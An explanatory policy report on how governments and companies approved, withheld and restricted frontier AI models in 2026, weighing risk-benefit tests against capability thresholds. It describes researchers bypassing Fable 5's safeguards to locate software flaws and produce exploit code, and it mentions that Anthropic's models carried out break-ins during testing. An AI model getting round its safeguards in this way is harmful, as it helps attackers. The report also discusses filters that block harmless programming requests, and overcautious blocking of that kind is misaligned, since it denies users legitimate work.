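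The two most detailed proposals for approving AI models differ on whether to measure benefits. *Safe Before Sale* (2023), which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, follows the FDA's example. It would require developers to show at several stages that their systems are effective as well as safe. This is close to a risk-benefit test, but a general model has no particular purpose by which to judge its effectiveness.

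*Certified Safe* proposes a system based on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. Before training, a company would have to predict how capable its model would be at various stages. Officials would compare the predictions with test results during training, and could order a pause if the model was far more capable than predicted. They would also write a list of safety requirements, each with a test. The company could release the model only if it met every requirement, regardless of how useful it was.

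The proposal gives examples of aircraft requirements, such as that emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after a crash landing, which anyone can check with a stopwatch. It has no equivalent list for AI, and it acknowledges that compiling a comprehensive one would be among the main difficulties. Aircraft rules have accumulated over decades, but officials still added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380.

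### More uncertainty before sale

In a 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for monitoring afterward.

This approach makes sense for errors that are too rare to show up in a test but common enough to count in use. Suppose a program that summarizes patients' records makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 2,000 summaries. A test on 1,000 summaries would probably include no such mistake. If hospitals then used the program a million times, it would make about 500 such mistakes, and the manufacturer could discover the problem by checking a sample large enough to include a few of them. Early patients would bear the risk, so the case for this approach is strongest when a doctor reads the original record anyway.

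Monitoring is much less useful for catastrophes. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of a huge outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. The chance of getting through ten years without one would fall only from 97% to 93%, so a regulator who saw no outbreak in that time would learn almost nothing about whether the model was dangerous. Monitoring could still pick up earlier signs, such as users who repeatedly ask for help with weapons, but the regulator would again have to guess how often such requests lead to an attack.

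### Which measurements are missing

The two tests need different information, and a threshold needs less of it if the limit is on capability.

| Measurement | Which test needs it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Both | Quick tests exist but can miss dangerous behavior |
| How much it helps people do harm | Both, unless the limit is on capability alone | A few trials, mostly of older models |
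| How many people would attempt harm, and how badly it would end | Risk-benefit tests and limits on risk | Mostly guesswork for biology, with better data for cyberattacks |
| How much good it does in each use | Risk-benefit tests | Trials for a few uses, with mixed results |
| How much of that good older or rival models already provide | Risk-benefit tests | Rarely measured |
| How much risk is acceptable | Thresholds | Mostly left to companies |

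A limit on capability needs the fewest measurements because it leaves out the hardest ones, those of harm and benefit. A company can show that its model scored below 20% on a hacking test, but whoever chose the 20% had to guess how much harm a model with that score would do and how much good the public would lose if companies withheld models that scored higher.

Gaps in the evidence on benefits may matter less when a regulator is deciding whether to delay one model for a few months. Suppose a new model would save ten million people ten minutes a week compared with the old one, and their time is worth $30 an hour. A three-month delay would cost about $650 million, leaving aside any medical or scientific discoveries. The delay would be worthwhile if releasing the model earlier added more than about a 1 in 1,500 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Doubling the estimated benefit would only move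 that cutoff to about 1 in 770. By comparison, even the middle half of the forecasters' estimates of the risk of a huge outbreak differed by a factor of 200.

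## Frontier models held back in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government held back several frontier models without any agreed test for doing so. The table covers three cases.

| Model | When | Who decided | Stated standard | Harm of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From April 7 | Anthropic | Safeguards strong enough for general release | Considered but not measured |
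| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12–30 | US government | None published | No published assessment |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26–July 9 | OpenAI, at the government's request | None published | OpenAI raised it, without an estimate |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced in April that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them.

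Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) why it held the model back. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs.

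Anthropic applied something close to a minimum safety threshold, because it would not release the model to everyone until the safeguards were good enough, however useful the model was. But giving some people access avoided part of the harm of withholding it. The FDA does something similar with thalidomide, which patients can get only under strict conditions. The approach depends on telling defenders from attackers, which is easy when the applicant is Microsoft but hard when it is an unknown freelance security researcher.

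In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as rated.

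Fixing the open-source flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, many of them volunteers, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Even if all 75 fixes came in the six weeks after the April announcement, fixing the roughly 3,900 serious flaws Anthropic expected to confirm would take more than six years at that rate. Anthropic expected the pace to improve, and thought it had probably missed some fixes because maintainers don't always announce them.

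In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If Mythos was no better, holding it back gave defenders little advantage. However, Anthropic reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks, which suggests that it was unusually good at least at exploiting flaws.

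The defenders' head start was probably short. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the company's new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, three months after Anthropic's announcement, although with safeguards against misuse. A company like Mozilla can fix hundreds of flaws in three months, but volunteers cannot work through thousands in that time.

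Anthropic recognized that limiting access left many defenders without help. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, extended access to about 150 more organizations, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers would probably need such tools, which would mean that well over 99% of them still lacked access. The White House had opposed an earlier plan to add 70 organizations, partly because it worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both them and the government.

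In October, Anthropic widened access by introducing three levels for security professionals who apply and qualify. These levels include access to a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

### Executive Order 14409

On the day Anthropic announced the expansion, President Trump signed the executive order he had postponed in May. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that officials had considered requiring government approval for new models, and that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had objected to parts of the order. The final version made participation voluntary and cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30.

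The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners.

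The NSA's threshold determines which models officials examine, not which ones a company may release. The order contains no standard for deciding that a model is too dangerous and no instruction to weigh its benefits. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license or permit. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, the order provides for testing but not a veto.

The testing program also has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that officials could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short. The benchmark also measures only hacking, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

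The White House said it completed the framework by its August 1 deadline, but did not publish it. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On August 4 officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies that were not invited did not know what it contained. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on September 10, and there have been no reports of its release since.

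Keeping the hacking problems secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them. But that doesn't explain why the White House won't publish the procedure, such as how a company submits a model or what happens if the company disagrees with the result. The FDA protects companies' trade secrets and still publishes its reviewers' reasons for approving new drugs. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

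### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government soon stopped a release by a different means, export controls. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards, to the general public, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners working on cyberdefense. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using either version, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone.

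The controls relied on export powers, not on the new executive order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called them an escalation in how the United States uses those powers. The controls were aimed at foreigners, but they led to a product being withdrawn from Americans too.

The government worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. DW reports that American officials also feared that foreign militaries and intelligence services could exploit flaws that advanced models find.

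Anthropic replied that the bypass created almost no marginal risk. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small, cheap models.

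Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, and the government and Amazon reviewed the evidence with Anthropic. If the result is right, an attacker gained nothing important from this bypass. Officials could still have worried that a small bypass was the first sign of a larger one. Comparing rival models can't settle that, because the larger bypass might unlock abilities the rivals lack. That possibility could justify a short suspension while experts investigated. It is a weaker reason for keeping the model offline for 18 days, especially as testers had spent thousands of hours before the release looking for a general way around the safeguards without finding one.

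Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that treating every narrow bypass as grounds for a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company doubts that any developer can currently make a model impossible to trick. A rule against all bypasses would therefore resemble the Delaney clause, which banned dyes even when their cancer risk was tiny. But nobody outside the government can tell whether officials were applying such a rule, because the letter to Anthropic did not explain their concern in detail.

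The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both versions on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

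Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His wording suggests a regulator with a veto, although an order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing power. Lutnick also said the work would strengthen American leadership in AI, but did not indicate how officials had weighed that benefit against the risk.

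Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the suspension cost users. As a rough estimate, suppose again that the new model would save ten million people ten minutes a week, and that their time is worth $30 an hour. Eighteen days without it would cost them about $130 million. The suspension would justify that cost if it removed a 1-in-5,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which would be worth $200 million, but not if it removed a 1-in-50,000 chance, which would be worth $20 million. Anthropic's tests of rival models suggest that the chance it removed was low.

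The calculation leaves out some losses. Security teams lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, though they could presumably keep using Mythos Preview because the order didn't cover older models. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it.

Users continued to lose some of the model's benefits after it came back. Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, and that its filters were already deliberately overcautious. A blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a programmer loses only the difference between the two models, which may be small for a simple bug and large for a difficult one. A risk-benefit test would need both the share of attacks that the filter stops and the number of harmless requests it blocks, but Anthropic published only the first.

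### GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted a restriction on GPT-5.6 before releasing it. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and on June 26 it released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not such tight limits. Quartz (2026) reports that two White House offices requested the restriction, and that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

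Under its own threshold, OpenAI could have sold the model with suitable safeguards. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, the strongest version, Sol, found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. The government did not publish a threshold of its own.

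The restriction also covered two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. GPT-5.5 was already on sale, and OpenAI described Terra as about as capable at half the price. Unless Terra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, holding it back can't have added much protection. The delay can't have hurt users much either, since most of them could pay more for GPT-5.5 for another two weeks.

OpenAI objected to making this kind of review the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. OpenAI did not quantify the harm of withholding them. It cooperated because it thought a short preview was the quickest way to a general release, which came 13 days later.

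OpenAI also argued for testing a model with a small group first, because benchmarks can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. During the preview, it wanted to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate work. The second question is about benefits, and OpenAI needs real customers to answer it.

A small preview is better at finding overcautious filters than rare ways around them. Suppose that the filters wrongly interrupt 1 user in 50, and that 1 user in 100,000 would work out a serious bypass. In a preview with 20,000 users, the filters would wrongly interrupt about 400 people, but the chance that anyone would find the bypass would be less than one in five. A release to 100 million people would include about 1,000 users who would find it. Developers therefore need expert attackers and automated searches to find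 rare bypasses. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computer-chip time on automated searches.

### The danger of political misuse

After the three restrictions, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, argued that the United States now had a disguised licensing system. Nobody outside the process knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The government had published neither a standard nor its reasons, and companies had no clear way to appeal. Cato also dislikes the FDA's approval process, but thought the FDA at least follows a procedure set by Congress and must decide on technical grounds.

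*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who similarly described the arrangement as an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. It also reports critics' fears that officials could use the arrangement to favor some companies over others.

In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the Cato analyst Juan Londoño warned that giving officials a say in who gets early access to frontier models could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this. It had refused to drop certain limits on how the military could use its models, and it sued after the Department of Defense labeled it a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors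 from using its technology.

The June restrictions don't prove that this happened. Two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic, it asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute, to limit a release. The government treated Anthropic more harshly, with a legal order and a complete shutdown, but officials had seen a report of a specific way around Fable 5's safeguards. Either political hostility or genuine concern could explain the difference, and outsiders can't tell which without the government's reasons. A government that acted in good faith would benefit from publishing them too.

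Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release, so Cato goes too far when it says the Fable episode shows that companies will probably face retaliation if they don't submit to voluntary tests. The episode is better evidence that passing such tests gave a company no assurance about what the government would do next. That weakens the incentive to take part, because a company that expects officials to act unpredictably may prefer to show them less.

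Some opponents of licensing worry instead that large companies will use safety rules to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting them build a "moat" this way, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A 30-day wait is an annoyance for a company with several models on sale but could ruin a start-up with only one. But most start-ups would never have to wait if the rule covered only models above a high level of capability.

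### Proposals for fairer testing

Even Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants Congress to create a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Cato would also prefer a law with clear limits over the current arrangement. A statute would require officials to justify a refusal and allow the company to challenge it. It wouldn't remove politics entirely. Cato says the FDA is open to political pressure too.

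Under the executive order, the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding outside assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also calls for published criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access.

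Outside assessors could catch technical mistakes, such as concluding that a model poses a new danger because it found a flaw that any model can find. They would offer less protection against political misuse, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the centers. The assessors would therefore be independent of the companies but not of the government. Published criteria might help more, because a company or hospital that met them could ask why officials had turned it down.

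Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score bypasses. Its current proposal has four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the bypass in Amazon's report would score very low on the first. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they might have settled the argument over Fable 5 in days.

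All four criteria measure risk. Officials could learn from a score that a bypass is serious, but not whether it is serious enough to justify withdrawing a model that millions of people use. The proposals don't specify whether officials should set a maximum score in advance, which would be a threshold, or weigh each score against the losses a suspension would cause.

### The September accord

In the fall the White House turned toward self-regulation. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire external auditors, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding",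 but it has no formal means of enforcement.

The accord is broader than the June release restrictions in that it covers models during training, while the restrictions controlled only who could use a finished model. Restrictions on customers could not have prevented the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which happened during the company's own tests. But the accord's auditors check whether a company's controls are working, not whether a model's risks are acceptable or its benefits justify them, so a company could pass its audit and still release a model that fails both tests.

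The companies met administration officials again on December 3 and agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* names the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would turn some of the same ideas, including outside evaluation, into law.
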